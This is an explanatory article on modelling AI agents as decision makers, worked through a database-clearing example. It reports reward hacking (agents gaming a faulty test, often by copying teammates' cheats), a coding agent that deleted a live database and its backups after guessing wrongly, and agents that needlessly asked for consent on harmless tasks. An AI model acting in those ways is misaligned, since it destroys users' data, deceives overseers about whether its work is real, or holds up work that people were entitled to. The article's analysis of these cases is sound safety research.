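# Modelling AI systems as decision makers in safety analysis: options, beliefs and uncertainty

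## What goes into a decision model of an AI system?

A decision model describes a system by its options, beliefs and aims so that an analyst can predict or judge its choices. The idea comes from decision theory, which philosophers, economists and statisticians developed to study the reasoning behind people's choices. Safety analysts now apply it to AI agents, which are programs that run commands, send messages or delete files without a person approving every step. Analysts often want to know what an agent will do in a situation where nobody has observed it yet, and a decision model lets them work that out.

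Here, a "belief" is a probability (also called a "credence") that the analyst attributes to the system because doing so helps explain or predict its choices. The term implies nothing about inner experience. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this approach the intentional stance. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, defends it for AI agents by pointing out that when an agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do. Beliefs matter to safety as much as aims do. In another of Levine's examples, a drone with the harmless goal of delivering a pizza sets it down in traffic because its map labels a highway as the address. How well such descriptions fit real systems is an empirical question.

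### Options, states, outcomes and utility

Most of the vocabulary comes from the statistician Leonard Savage's 1954 theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out. Savage distinguished states of the world, which the decision maker does not control and may be unsure about, from outcomes, which are the good or bad results that matter to it. An option, which Savage called an "act", assigns an outcome to each state. For example, walking without an umbrella leads to a miserable wet walk if it rains and a very comfortable one if it does not.

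*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) applies the same scheme to customer service, where companies already use AI agents. A customer wants a refund for a defective product. The options are to refund at once, to refuse, or to ask for the product back and inspect it. Each state combines the price of the item, whether it works and whether the customer is telling the truth. Each outcome combines the money the retailer gains or loses and whether the case meets the retailer's returns policy.

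Two sets of numbers complete the model. The system's beliefs give each state *s* a probability *P(s)*, and its aims give each outcome a utility *u*, a measure of how good that outcome is. The expected utility of an option *f* is the utility of each possible outcome, weighted by the probability of the state that produces it:

$$U(f)=\sum_i P(s_i)\,u(f(s_i))$$

The standard rule is to choose the option for which this sum is highest.

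Utility numbers are partly arbitrary, since multiplying them all by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, changes no choice. Their relative spacing is meaningful, and decision theorists measure it with gambles. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. If the traveller is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. Savage proved that anyone whose preferences obey certain axioms chooses as if maximising expected utility, with some probabilities and some utilities. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Decision Theory* points out that these numbers need not be the person's actual beliefs and desires.

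### A worked example: clearing a database

Suppose a company asks an AI agent to clear unused tables out of a database, and the agent finds a table that looks unused. Let *p* be the probability that it is unused. Deleting the table is worth +10 if it is unused and −100 if it is needed. The agent can also ask a person first, which subtracts 1 from the value of the outcome. The person then allows the deletion only if it is safe. Stopping is worth 0. These figures are invented to keep the arithmetic short.

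| Option | Table is unused (probability *p*) | Table is needed (probability 1 − *p*) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | +10 | −100 | 110*p* − 100 |
| Ask first | +9 | −1 | 10*p* − 1 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The payoffs are lopsided because an agent's mistakes can be hard to undo. *Designing for Doubt* (2026), which argues for building agents that can decline to act, contrasts a chatbot's wrong answer with an agent's wrong action. A deleted record can go on causing damage whatever the agent does next, and an early mistake may remove the ways of correcting it.

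Deleting beats asking when 110*p* − 100 is greater than 10*p* − 1, that is, when *p* exceeds 0.99. Asking beats stopping when *p* exceeds 0.1. An agent that maximises expected utility therefore asks when *p* is between 0.1 and 0.99.

If the agent cannot ask, it must choose between deleting and stopping, and it deletes once *p* exceeds 100/110, or about 0.91. An agent that puts the probability at 0.95 would ask if it could, for an expected 8.5. Without that option it deletes, for an expected 4.5, although its beliefs and aims are the same. So if the agent's software gives it no way to reach anyone, an analyst who assumes that it can ask will wrongly predict that it will ask instead of deleting.

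A wrong belief can lead an agent to a bad choice even when its list of options is complete. Suppose the agent believes that *p* is 0.995 when the true figure is 0.9, meaning that nine of every ten tables that look like this one are unused. By the agent's estimate, deleting is worth 9.45 and asking 8.95, so it deletes. At the true probability, deleting is worth −1 and asking 8, so the agent does nine points worse than if it had asked, when it expected to do half a point better. To see this, the analyst needs both a subjective model, which is the account the system acts on, and an objective model, which is the analyst's own account of how the environment works. The analyst uses the subjective model to predict the choice and the objective model to calculate its actual expected value.

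PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses, had a real case of this kind in April 2026. The AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) reports that a coding agent hit a credential mismatch during a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. Instead of stopping to ask for help, the agent deleted a storage volume, and the company lost its live database and the volume-level backups. TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* quotes the agent's later statement that it had "guessed" the deletion would affect only staging. If that statement is accurate, the agent held an overconfident belief about what the deletion would affect, but what a model writes after the event is weak evidence of what guided its choice.

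Expected utility also lets a large enough gain outweigh any finite loss, which designers do not always want. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) compares the net utility of acting, asking and doing nothing, much as above, but treats permission differently. An agent without authorisation may ask for it but may not act, however great the benefit. In a decision model, this rule is a restriction on the options. The framework also caps the probability of a severe loss. If the cap on losing a needed table were one in a thousand, the agent could delete the table without asking only if *p* were at least 0.999.

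### How an observation changes a belief

The figure of 0.995 could have come about like this. The agent starts at 0.9, because nine in ten tables of this sort turn out to be unused. It then reads last month's query log and finds no entry for the table. An unused table always leaves an empty log. A needed table, the agent assumes, would leave one only 4.5 per cent of the time. Bayes's rule multiplies the earlier probability of each state by the probability of the observation in that state, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

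$$P(\text{unused}\mid\text{empty log})=\frac{0.9\times 1}{0.9\times 1+0.1\times 0.045}\approx 0.995$$

But if somebody had switched logging off, the log would always be empty, even for a table that was needed. The agent should then have entered 1 instead of 0.045, and the formula would again give 0.9. The agent's arithmetic would be correct, but its assumption about why logs are empty would be wrong, and checking the calculation would not reveal that. Levine calls such a set of assumptions the agent's world-model and stresses that the world may not match it.

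When the situation can change between observations, the system updates its beliefs in two steps. It first predicts the result of its last action, then corrects that prediction using what it observes. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) gives the example of an agent in a corridor of four squares. The third square is the goal, and it looks different from the other three, which look alike. The agent begins with a belief of one third in each of the ordinary squares and tries to move east, which works nine times in ten and otherwise sends it west. If it does not see the goal, its beliefs in squares one, two and four become 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45. After a second attempt with the same result, its belief in square four rises to 0.736, so it has learned a good deal about where it is without seeing the goal.

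### Hidden states and repeated choices

The corridor is a small partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The analyst specifies the possible states, actions and observations, the rewards, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and the probability of each observation in each state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The system does not observe the state directly, so it keeps a belief about the state and updates it at each step. Kaelbling and colleagues explain that this belief, if the system computes it correctly, sums up everything relevant in the past. A policy, which is a rule for choosing actions, therefore needs only the current belief.

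Unlike the one-shot table for the database, a POMDP represents decisions over time. It also treats gathering information as an action like any other, so asking a question carries a penalty and affects later beliefs.

The best-known example in the paper has nearly the same payoffs as the database example. An agent faces two doors, with a tiger behind one. The payoff is 10 for opening the safe door, −100 for opening the tiger's door and −1 for listening, which identifies the tiger's door correctly only 85 per cent of the time. Starting from even odds, hearing one growl on the left raises the agent's belief that the tiger is there to 0.85, and a second raises it to about 0.97. The best long-run policy is to keep listening until one side has had two more growls than the other. If listening is right only 65 per cent of the time, the agent must wait for a lead of five. The person in the database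 example is never wrong, so one question is enough. With a less reliable informant, the agent might do best to ask several times before touching the database.

### Drawing the model as a graph

A POMDP of this form requires the analyst to list every state, which Kaelbling and colleagues consider a weakness of their methods. With a causal influence diagram, the analyst can first record what affects what, and what the decision maker can see, before supplying any numbers.

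*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines a causal influence diagram as a graph with three types of node, joined by arrows that never form a loop. Chance nodes stand for facts about the environment, decision nodes for the system's choices and utility nodes for what it tries to maximise. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), chance nodes are round, decision nodes square and utility nodes diamond-shaped. Solid arrows show causal influence, while a dotted arrow into a decision node is an information link, which means that the system observes the variable at the start of the arrow before choosing.

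In the database example, one round node represents whether anyone needs the table. A solid arrow runs from it to a second round node, the query log, and a dotted arrow runs from the log to the square decision node. Arrows run to the utility diamond from the decision node and the first round node. No arrow runs directly from the first round node to the decision node, because the agent cannot see whether anyone needs the table.

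Analysts first used influence diagrams to help people make better decisions. Everitt and colleagues instead use them to predict how a trained system will behave, assuming it follows an optimal policy, one that maximizes the expected total of the utility nodes. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) uses Dennett's terms to explain that an influence diagram can represent an intentional stance towards a system, whereas an ordinary causal graph can represent a physical stance.

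In the diagram, the value of information about a variable is how much the best attainable expected utility rises when an information link is added from that variable to the decision. At a *p* of 0.9, an agent that cannot ask does best to stop, for a utility of 0, while an agent that knew the table's status would expect 9. Knowing the status is therefore worth 9 points, and asking uses up only 1, so the agent asks. At 0.995 knowing is worth only half a point, so the agent does better not to ask. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) proves a related result for agents that can give up some utility to run an imperfect check before acting on a premise that may be false. Checking is worthwhile only when the harm from a false premise falls within a middle range. Outside that range the result would not change the decision, because the agent would act regardless if the harm were lower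 and would not act regardless if it were higher.

Everitt and colleagues proved that, for a single decision, the arrows in the model's diagram are enough to determine whether a variable could ever be worth observing, without any numbers. In their example, a university predicts applicants' grades. Race affects which school a student attends, the school affects the student's education, and gender affects neither. Knowing an applicant's gender therefore would not help an optimal predictor. If the school is an input, however, the predictions may be affected by race even though race is not an input. Removing the school from the inputs prevents this.

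Agents can also use such diagrams themselves. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting*, had language models draw a causal influence diagram of their task and consult it before acting. On 4,050 tests with risky code, an agent built on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, refused 47 per cent of the time with the diagram, against 31 per cent with an ordinary safety prompt. However, some agents completed fewer harmless phone tasks, mainly because they stopped to request consent before reading a text message. In the terms of the database example, they asked when there was too little doubt about the answer to justify asking.

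### Whose uncertainty, and about what?

An agent may be unsure what to do with a database table because it does not know whether any program still reads it. This is uncertainty about the world, which logs, code searches and trial runs can reduce.

The system may also know every such fact and still not know what the owner wants. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents recognise when not to act, includes the request "clean up my Gmail", which could mean archiving, deleting or unsubscribing. Reading the mailbox does not reveal which. Similarly, a table may hold old invoices that no program uses. Deleting them has a value of 10 if the owner considers them clutter, but −100 if the owner is keeping them for the auditors. The threshold for deleting without asking is 0.99 once more, but now the relevant evidence is what the owner says and does. Benavoli and colleagues adopt this as a design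 principle, in which the system starts out unsure of people's preferences and treats human behaviour as the ultimate source of information about them. An analyst can enter both facts and wishes as hidden states in a POMDP, which is convenient but makes it easy to forget that they require different evidence.

The analyst, meanwhile, is unsure about the system because, as Levine notes, the same behaviour is consistent with many pairings of a world-model and a goal. Suppose the agent deletes a table without asking. It may put *p* at 0.995 and value the outcomes as its owner does. It may put *p* at 0.95 but count a wrong deletion as a loss of only 10, in which case it deletes whenever *p* exceeds 0.9. Or it may not consider asking as an option. Correcting the log would help only in the first case.

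Mixing up the analyst's uncertainty with the system's produces wrong predictions. Suppose the true figure is 0.9, and the analyst thinks there is a one-in-five chance that a faulty log has raised the agent's belief to 0.995; otherwise the agent believes 0.9. Acknowledged uncertainty means keeping both possibilities in the model, each with its own probability, rather than replacing them with a single best guess. The agent then asks in four cases out of five and deletes without asking in the fifth, for an expected value of 6.2. If the analyst instead averaged the two beliefs and modelled an agent with a belief of 0.919, that agent would always ask. The analyst would then predict an expected value of 8 and no unasked deletions, when the chance of one is 20 per cent. Where the evidence cannot support even the one-in-five estimate, analysts can work with a set of probabilities.

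## Do AI systems behave enough like decision makers for the model to apply?

Describing a system in terms of options, beliefs and aims is useful only if it helps to predict what the system will do, because an analyst can write such a description for almost anything, including a rock. For language models, the evidence up to late 2026 is mixed. Their choices between described outcomes are surprisingly consistent, but have been a poor guide to how the same models behave in other tasks.

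### The intentional stance

Dennett distinguished three ways to predict a system's behaviour. Someone taking the physical stance works from the system's materials and the laws of physics. Someone taking the design stance assumes that the system works as its makers intended, as people do when they set an alarm clock without knowing what is inside. Someone taking the intentional stance asks what a rational agent with certain beliefs and desires would do in the system's place. For example, a chess computer's circuits are too complicated for an opponent to follow, but Dennett noted that an opponent who assumes the computer knows the rules and wants to win can rule out most of its legal moves.

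On this view, whether a system has beliefs depends largely on how much the stance helps. The stance adds almost nothing for a thermostat, since "it turns the heating on below 20 degrees" already describes everything the device does. Levine grants that the goals of calculators and compilers belong solely to the people using them. AI agents are harder to describe without mentioning goals, because they carry out long tasks using steps that nobody specified in advance. One measure of this is how long a skilled person would need for the software tasks that AI systems complete about half the time. Levine reports that this grew from seconds in 2019 to about sixteen hours by May 2026.

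### What the representation theorems prove

The intentional stance assumes a rational agent, and decision theorists have tried to spell out what that requires. The best-known answer, from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, concerns preferences between lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with a probability for each. Their theorem has four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
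- Transitivity: an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Continuity: a tiny change in probability does not abruptly reverse a preference. An agent that refused even the smallest chance of losing data, whatever the benefit, would break this axiom.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change which is better. An agent that prefers asking to stopping must also prefer a coin toss between asking and deleting to a coin toss between stopping and deleting.

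If an agent's preferences satisfy all four, there is a utility function *u* such that the agent weakly prefers lottery *L* to lottery *M* exactly when *L* has at least as high an expected utility:

$$L\succeq M\iff\sum_\omega L(\omega)\,u(\omega)\ \ge\ \sum_\omega M(\omega)\,u(\omega)$$

The probabilities in these lotteries are given, whereas Savage's theorem derives both probabilities and utilities. Savage's axioms also require a complete and transitive ranking. The most important of the others is the sure-thing principle: states in which two options have the same result should not affect the choice between them. The agent must also value an outcome equally whichever state produces it, and its choice of which event to bet on must not depend on the size of the prize. Together with some technical conditions, these axioms fix a probability for every event and the utilities up to a change of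 scale.

Both theorems apply only if a system meets their axioms, and they give no evidence that any particular AI system does. They also leave open what such a system would value. Its preferences might concern only the wording of its next message. The resulting numbers need not correspond to anything inside the system.

Whether an agent looks consistent also depends on what the analyst counts as an outcome. An agent that asks before deleting on Mondays but not on Tuesdays, in otherwise identical situations, looks inconsistent. The inconsistency disappears if the analyst counts "deleted without asking on a Tuesday" as a separate outcome. Any behaviour can be made to look consistent in this way. If the analyst assigns a utility of 1 to exactly what the system did and 0 to everything else, the system becomes a perfect maximiser. The theorems therefore help with prediction only after the analyst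 has committed to a limited list of outcomes.

### Can an incoherent agent be exploited?

One reason to expect capable systems to obey the axioms is that an agent that breaks them can lose money for nothing. Suppose an agent prefers cloud provider A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a dollar to switch to a provider it prefers. Starting with A, it pays to move to C, pays again to move to B, and pays a third time to return to A, having lost three dollars. Levine suggests that competition may eliminate such agents over time, leaving ones that an analyst can model as maximising something even if nobody designed them that way.

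This is a good argument for transitivity, at least where someone is around to offer the trades, but a much weaker one for completeness. An agent choosing a backup service may rank neither the faster one nor the more private one above the other, and still rank neither higher after a five-dollar discount on the faster one. Such an agent is not indifferent between the two, because an indifferent agent would prefer the discounted service.

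Such an agent could be exploited too, but it can avoid this by never taking an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. Without this rule, it might swap the discounted fast service for the private one, and then swap that for the fast one at full price, which it ranks below what it had at the start. With the rule, it refuses the second swap because it has already given up the discounted fast service. No series of swaps can then leave it worse off than it started, and it never has to decide whether speed or privacy matters more.

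Critics answer that the agent's choices now depend on its history, so an analyst who includes that history in the outcomes can call it a utility maximiser after all. That is correct, but it relies on the same freedom to redescribe outcomes that can make any behaviour look like maximisation. An analyst who assumed a utility function over backup services alone would still predict this agent wrongly. (Some researchers want to build incomplete preferences into agents deliberately, so that they do not resist being shut down.)

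### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

A system's behaviour alone does not always show whether it is a decision maker. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would adopt a different policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe does not meet this definition, because it would not change size if the pipe were wider.

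The simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go only 75 per cent of the time. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9. Going right therefore gets the cheese with a probability of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left with a probability of 0.3. If an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, the mouse switches to going left. It also switches if the cheese is still usually on the right but the ice sends the mouse the wrong way three times out of four.

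The same method can separate what the mouse wants from what it uses to get it. If the experimenter hands out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up, the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice. This shows that its position mattered only as a means to the cheese. Kenton and colleagues built an algorithm that uses such experiments to draw a system's causal influence diagram, and proved that the diagram is correct under certain assumptions. One is that any agents present choose optimally in every situation the experimenter creates. In practice, a system that fails to respond may not be an agent, or it may be an imperfect agent that did not notice the change.

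A thermostat fails the test because, if someone connects it to a cooler instead of a heater, it keeps turning the cooler on as the room gets colder. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler, so the thermostat and its designers together pass. Kenton and colleagues make the same distinction in reinforcement learning, in which developers train a system by rewarding some actions more than others. Training in a different environment would produce a different policy, but a finished policy generally would not change if its environment did, because nothing in it adapts after training.

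A language model's weights are also fixed after training, but the model may act differently if a user tells it about a change, as one would tell a person. An experimenter can therefore run the causal test by changing the consequences described in the prompt, as some of the studies below do.

The test also has practical uses. In the work on causal influence diagrams described in the previous section, Everitt and colleagues proposed a recommendation system that would maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of actual clicks. They concluded from its diagram that the system would have no incentive to change people's opinions. Kenton and colleagues found that this conclusion depends on where the user model comes from. If engineers fit the model to past clicks, a change in how people react to recommended content changes the predictions, which in turn changes the system's policy.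 The system then responds to its influence on people much as the mouse responds to the ice, and the original diagram does not show this.

### How consistent are the choices of language models?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether a utility function could summarise the preferences of 23 language models. They assembled 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They then asked each model to choose between pairs of them, answering only "A" or "B". They put each question in both orders and fitted a statistical model in which every outcome has an average utility *μ* and a variance *σ²*. For any two outcomes, numbered 1 and 2, it takes the gap between the averages and scales it by how much the utilities vary:

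$$z=\frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}}$$

The normal distribution then converts *z* into the probability that the language model picks outcome 1. When two outcomes have the same average utility, the model is equally likely to pick either. The further apart their average utilities are, the more reliably it picks the one with the higher average.

The fit was better for more capable models. If a model answered at random, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a cycle like the one with the cloud providers. For the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent did. As models improved, the utility of a gamble also came closer to the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities, as the expected-utility formula requires. Some of the fitted values were disturbing. According to them, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives.

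Part of this consistency may come from the format. A model that always answered "A" would look indifferent between all the options, not inconsistent, because its answers in the two orders would cancel out. The models also couldn't say that they had no preference. When Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (*Randomness, Not Representation*, 2025) let a model declare itself indifferent, the main findings about the value of different lives did not replicate. They also gave five models of the same generation 180 questions from international opinion surveys. Reversing the order of the answers, or asking for a number instead of the words, often changed the models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries.

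Ford, Bahk and colleagues found similar problems when they described a customer's tastes to six models and asked about prices in two ways (*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, 2026). A model that estimates the customer would pay $400 for one flight and $300 for another should also estimate that the customer would be indifferent between them if the first cost $100 more. The two kinds of answer disagreed so much, and so persistently, that no single utility function could reproduce them. Because the models were judging somebody else's preferences, the results bear mainly on agents that must estimate what a user wants.

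In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), models chose between a premium product and an ordinary one. The average model was more than twice as likely to choose the premium product when the prompt suggested pleasure than when it suggested practical use. Some of that difference may be sensible, since calling a purchase a special treat hints at what the buyer wants. Paying with a gift card instead of a checking account had a smaller effect, raising premium choices by 36 per cent, but that effect is harder to defend.

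### Do models work harder for outcomes they rank highly?

If a model's ranking of outcomes reflects its aims, offering it an outcome it ranks highly should change what it does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models. They first worked out how each model ranked outcomes such as saving the lives of people of different nationalities or adopting various policies. They then asked each model for essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and told it that a sponsor would bring about an outcome if its work won a competition. The outcome came from the top third of the model's ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other. Judges who could not see the offer compared the two pieces of work.

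The work done for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, indistinguishable from chance. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives produced no better work than no prize. When the prompt directly appealed to the models to try hard, their work won 76.8 per cent of comparisons against work from the same prompt without the appeal, so they were capable of better work.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that such rankings do not act as incentives. The decision model could still apply if the AI models did not believe the offer. The expected gain from trying harder is the value of the prize multiplied by the increase in the chance of getting it, and that increase is zero for a model that believes no sponsor exists. But disbelief does not fully explain the results, because the quality of the models' work fell when the prize was something harmful. That work won only 40.5 per cent of comparisons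 against work done with no prize on offer, although safety training could have caused this drop without the models weighing any consequences.

*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) reports a similar result with two models and 60 tasks whose results could be checked. Over 240 runs, persuasive language about incentives had no detectable effect on success, although a trial of this size could miss a small one. A policy that allocated resources such as stronger models and longer thinking time raised success on the hardest tasks from 60 to 100 per cent, at 4.8 times the cost. In the decision model, this policy changed what the agent was able to do but not its aims.

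Models' rankings do sometimes predict their behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman cite work by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and which requests they refused, while the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. Giving advice is closer to stating a preference than writing a good incident report is.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test and told agents to report a task they could not complete. Most of the agents ran on an OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. 7 per cent of them cheated when working alone, compared with 94 per cent when a shared record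 showed that a teammate had cheated and the system had accepted the work.

The weights were the same in both cases, so it might seem that no fixed utility function could explain the jump. But a fixed utility function does not imply fixed behaviour, because beliefs and options can change. Suppose an agent values acceptance at *v* and counts breaking the rule as a loss of *k*. It believes that a cheat will be accepted with probability *q*, and honest code with probability *h*. Cheating then has the higher expected utility when

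$$(q-h)\,v>k$$

Several results fit the model. Telling agents in one sentence that code passing the visible tests is accepted should raise *q* and lower *h*. With that sentence and an empty record, 30 of 68 agents cheated, against 4 of 68 without it. Seeing six honest teammates fail should lower *h*, and it raised cheating from 0 to 14 per cent. A line reporting that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat should lower *q*, and copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent. Agents should also carry beliefs learned on one problem over to the next. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, against 32 per cent of those that had not seen one. Most of that difference disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

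Other results fit the model less well. Most agents copied a cheat labelled "rejected", even though the label is evidence that cheating fails. When an AI reviewer turned down all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record still cheated. Vaid points out that even a rejected cheat shows an agent how to pass the faulty test, which amounts to adding an option. That probably explains only part of the effect, since showing a working cheat to agents on their own, without attributing it to anyone, raised cheating only from 4 to 12 out of 60. All 84 agents copied an accepted cheat when the record presented it as a teammate's work, but only 72 of 84 did when it presented the identical code as their own earlier attempt. Because the payoffs were the same in both cases, an analyst would have to explain the difference by supposing that agents expect different treatment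 for copying a teammate, or that they value doing what teammates do.

A fixed utility function can therefore account for much of the pattern, but only if the analyst also tracks how each message changes the agent's beliefs and options. If the analyst adds a new aim after every surprising result, the model can fit any result but can't predict new ones. A fairer test would estimate *k* and *v* from some of the conditions and use them to predict behaviour in the others.

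The models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. The formula can describe this with a very large *k*. An analyst could equally say that the rule removes cheating from the model's options, because the results fit both descriptions.

### Why a trained system may not aim at its reward

Developers cannot avoid this measurement by reading a system's utility function off the reward they used in training, because training can only distinguish between aims that lead to different behaviour in the training environment. Suppose developers reward a database agent for deleting unused tables, and in training the unused tables, and no others, have names beginning with "tmp". An agent that aims to remove unused tables earns the same reward as one that aims to remove tables with "tmp" names, or one that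 aims to get a high score. The three aims lead to different behaviour only later, perhaps when an employee gives a table that is in use a name beginning with "tmp".

Levine notes that trained agents often do not adopt the reward as their utility function, especially in conditions unlike those of training. No theory yet predicts an agent's aims from how it was trained. The causal test helps explain why those aims can differ from the reward. The training process adapts to changes in the reward, so by this test the reward is its aim. But the reward no longer adjusts the finished policy, so an analyst needs separate evidence of what, if anything, the policy aims at.

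### Predictors and role-players

Developers first train language models to predict text by assigning probabilities to the next word or part of a word, and only later to follow instructions and complete tasks. A rival description therefore treats the model as a role-player that continues a text the way a character suggested by the text would. On this view, the character may have aims but the model has no fixed ones, and a change of context can bring in a different character.

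A system with fixed aims should respond to the stakes, while a role-player should respond to cues about who it is, so the two descriptions give different forecasts when only one of these changes. Zhou and Ackerman's results favour the role-player description. Raising the stakes made no difference, but work from a prompt ending "You are a world-class essayist" (or translator, and so on) beat work from one saying "skilled" 61.2 per cent of the time. However, the model may also have inferred from the phrase what standard the user expected, which would be a change in belief.

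Vaid's results are hard for both sides to explain. The agent repeated its own earlier cheating less often than it copied a teammate's. A simple role-player should repeat its own cheating at least as readily, because seeing that it cheated before gives it strong reason to infer that it is playing a cheater.

Much of the time, an AI system playing a competent engineer does roughly what an engineer with the character's beliefs and aims would do, so the analyst can apply the decision model to the character. The risk is that something in the system's surroundings, such as a teammate's message, changes the character halfway through the job.

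Levine describes another predictor theory, active inference, which comes from neuroscience and is separate from role-play. It represents a goal as a probability distribution *g* over the observations a system would like to receive, and the system acts to make its observations likely under *g*. If the analyst sets the utility of an observation *x* to log *g(x)*, this part of the theory amounts to maximising expected utility. The theory also adds a term that rewards information for its own sake. In the database example, an agent that was 99.5 per cent sure the table was unused did half a point better by deleting it than by asking first. An active inference system might still ask if the information was worth more than half a point to it.

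### When the decision model predicts well

The decision-maker model works best on tasks similar to those used to fit it. In Zhou and Ackerman's study, utilities fitted to some of an AI model's choices correctly predicted 94 per cent of its other choices in the same format. Mazeika and colleagues also asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60 per cent of the time, which is well above chance with many paintings to choose from. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models in economic games. It analysed only the final round, where there is no future to plan for, but the fitted preferences still consistently mispredicted the payoffs that the models obtained for themselves. When the task was writing an essay,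 the rankings predicted nothing.

Whether the model applies also depends on several other conditions. The system has to be able to learn about a change in consequences through observation, a description or retraining. The options should differ a good deal in value, because rewording the question can easily mask the effect of a small difference. It helps if training has made the system competent in that kind of situation. The analyst also has to reproduce the context, including any record of what other agents have done, since an analyst who tested Vaid's agents only in isolation would have expected 7 per cent of them to cheat.

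For the database agent, this means running it in a copy of the company's system, with its real instructions and tools. The analyst can then vary the evidence that a table is unused, the harm from deleting the wrong one and the effort of reaching a person. If the agent asks a person more often as the harm grows and less often as the evidence improves, the decision model has a good chance of predicting its behaviour in that system. Asking the agent whether it cares about data would give much weaker evidence that the model applies.

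## How do analysts list the actions open to a system?

An analyst will mispredict a system if the option it takes is missing from the list of actions, even if the system chooses exactly as the decision model assumes. The database agent in the earlier examples can only delete the table, ask a person or stop. A real agent with access to a company's systems could do far more, so the analyst has to decide which actions to list.

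### Actions, values and broad plans

In a POMDP, the list is the action set, from which the system picks one action at each step. The set can depend on the state, since an agent cannot delete a table that has already gone. An analyst may also want to list whole plans, which specify what to do after every possible series of observations, but these multiply quickly. With three actions and ten steps, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, fixed sequences. If the agent also receives one of two possible observations after each step and can react to it, the number of plans is

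$$3^{1+2+4+\dots+2^9}=3^{1023}$$

which has 489 digits. Planning programs cope by discarding any plan that is not the best one for at least some belief.

In a causal influence diagram, the options are the values that a decision node can take. The diagram shows the node as a square but doesn't list those values, so two analysts can draw the same diagram with different options in mind. The difference matters once they add numbers. For example, seeing the query log is worth nothing to an agent that can only delete, because no log entry could change what it does.

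Analysts who study more capable systems often work with a few broad plans instead of single actions. In its risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic assesses "priority pathways", and one concern is that a model might alter the results of AI safety research. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in a series of essays on the alignment problem, simplifies further and compares only an AI's best option that involves going rogue with its best option that does not. Each broad plan covers countless sequences of commands, which keeps the list short. But to value a plan, the analyst has to guess the best way to carry it out, and a capable system may find a better one.

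### What is possible, what the system can do and what it considers

People use "available" in three senses. An action is possible if the environment permits it, for instance because the software accepts the command and the permissions allow it. A system is able to perform the action if it also has the skill and resources. The system considers the action if its search for plans generates that action. Carlsmith similarly traces an AI's options to its environment, its capabilities and its model of the world.

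Suppose the database agent finds a table that only an old payroll program might still read. The three lists could look like this:

| Action | Possible? | Able? | Considered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the table | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rename the table, wait a month, then delete it | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rewrite the payroll program so that it no longer needs the table | Yes | No, the agent makes too many errors | Yes |
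| Delete the table and restore it from a backup if anyone complains | No, the backups stopped last month | No | Yes |

A system sometimes considers options that are not possible, as the last row shows. The agent in that row does not know that the backups have stopped, so it underestimates the harm from deleting the wrong table.

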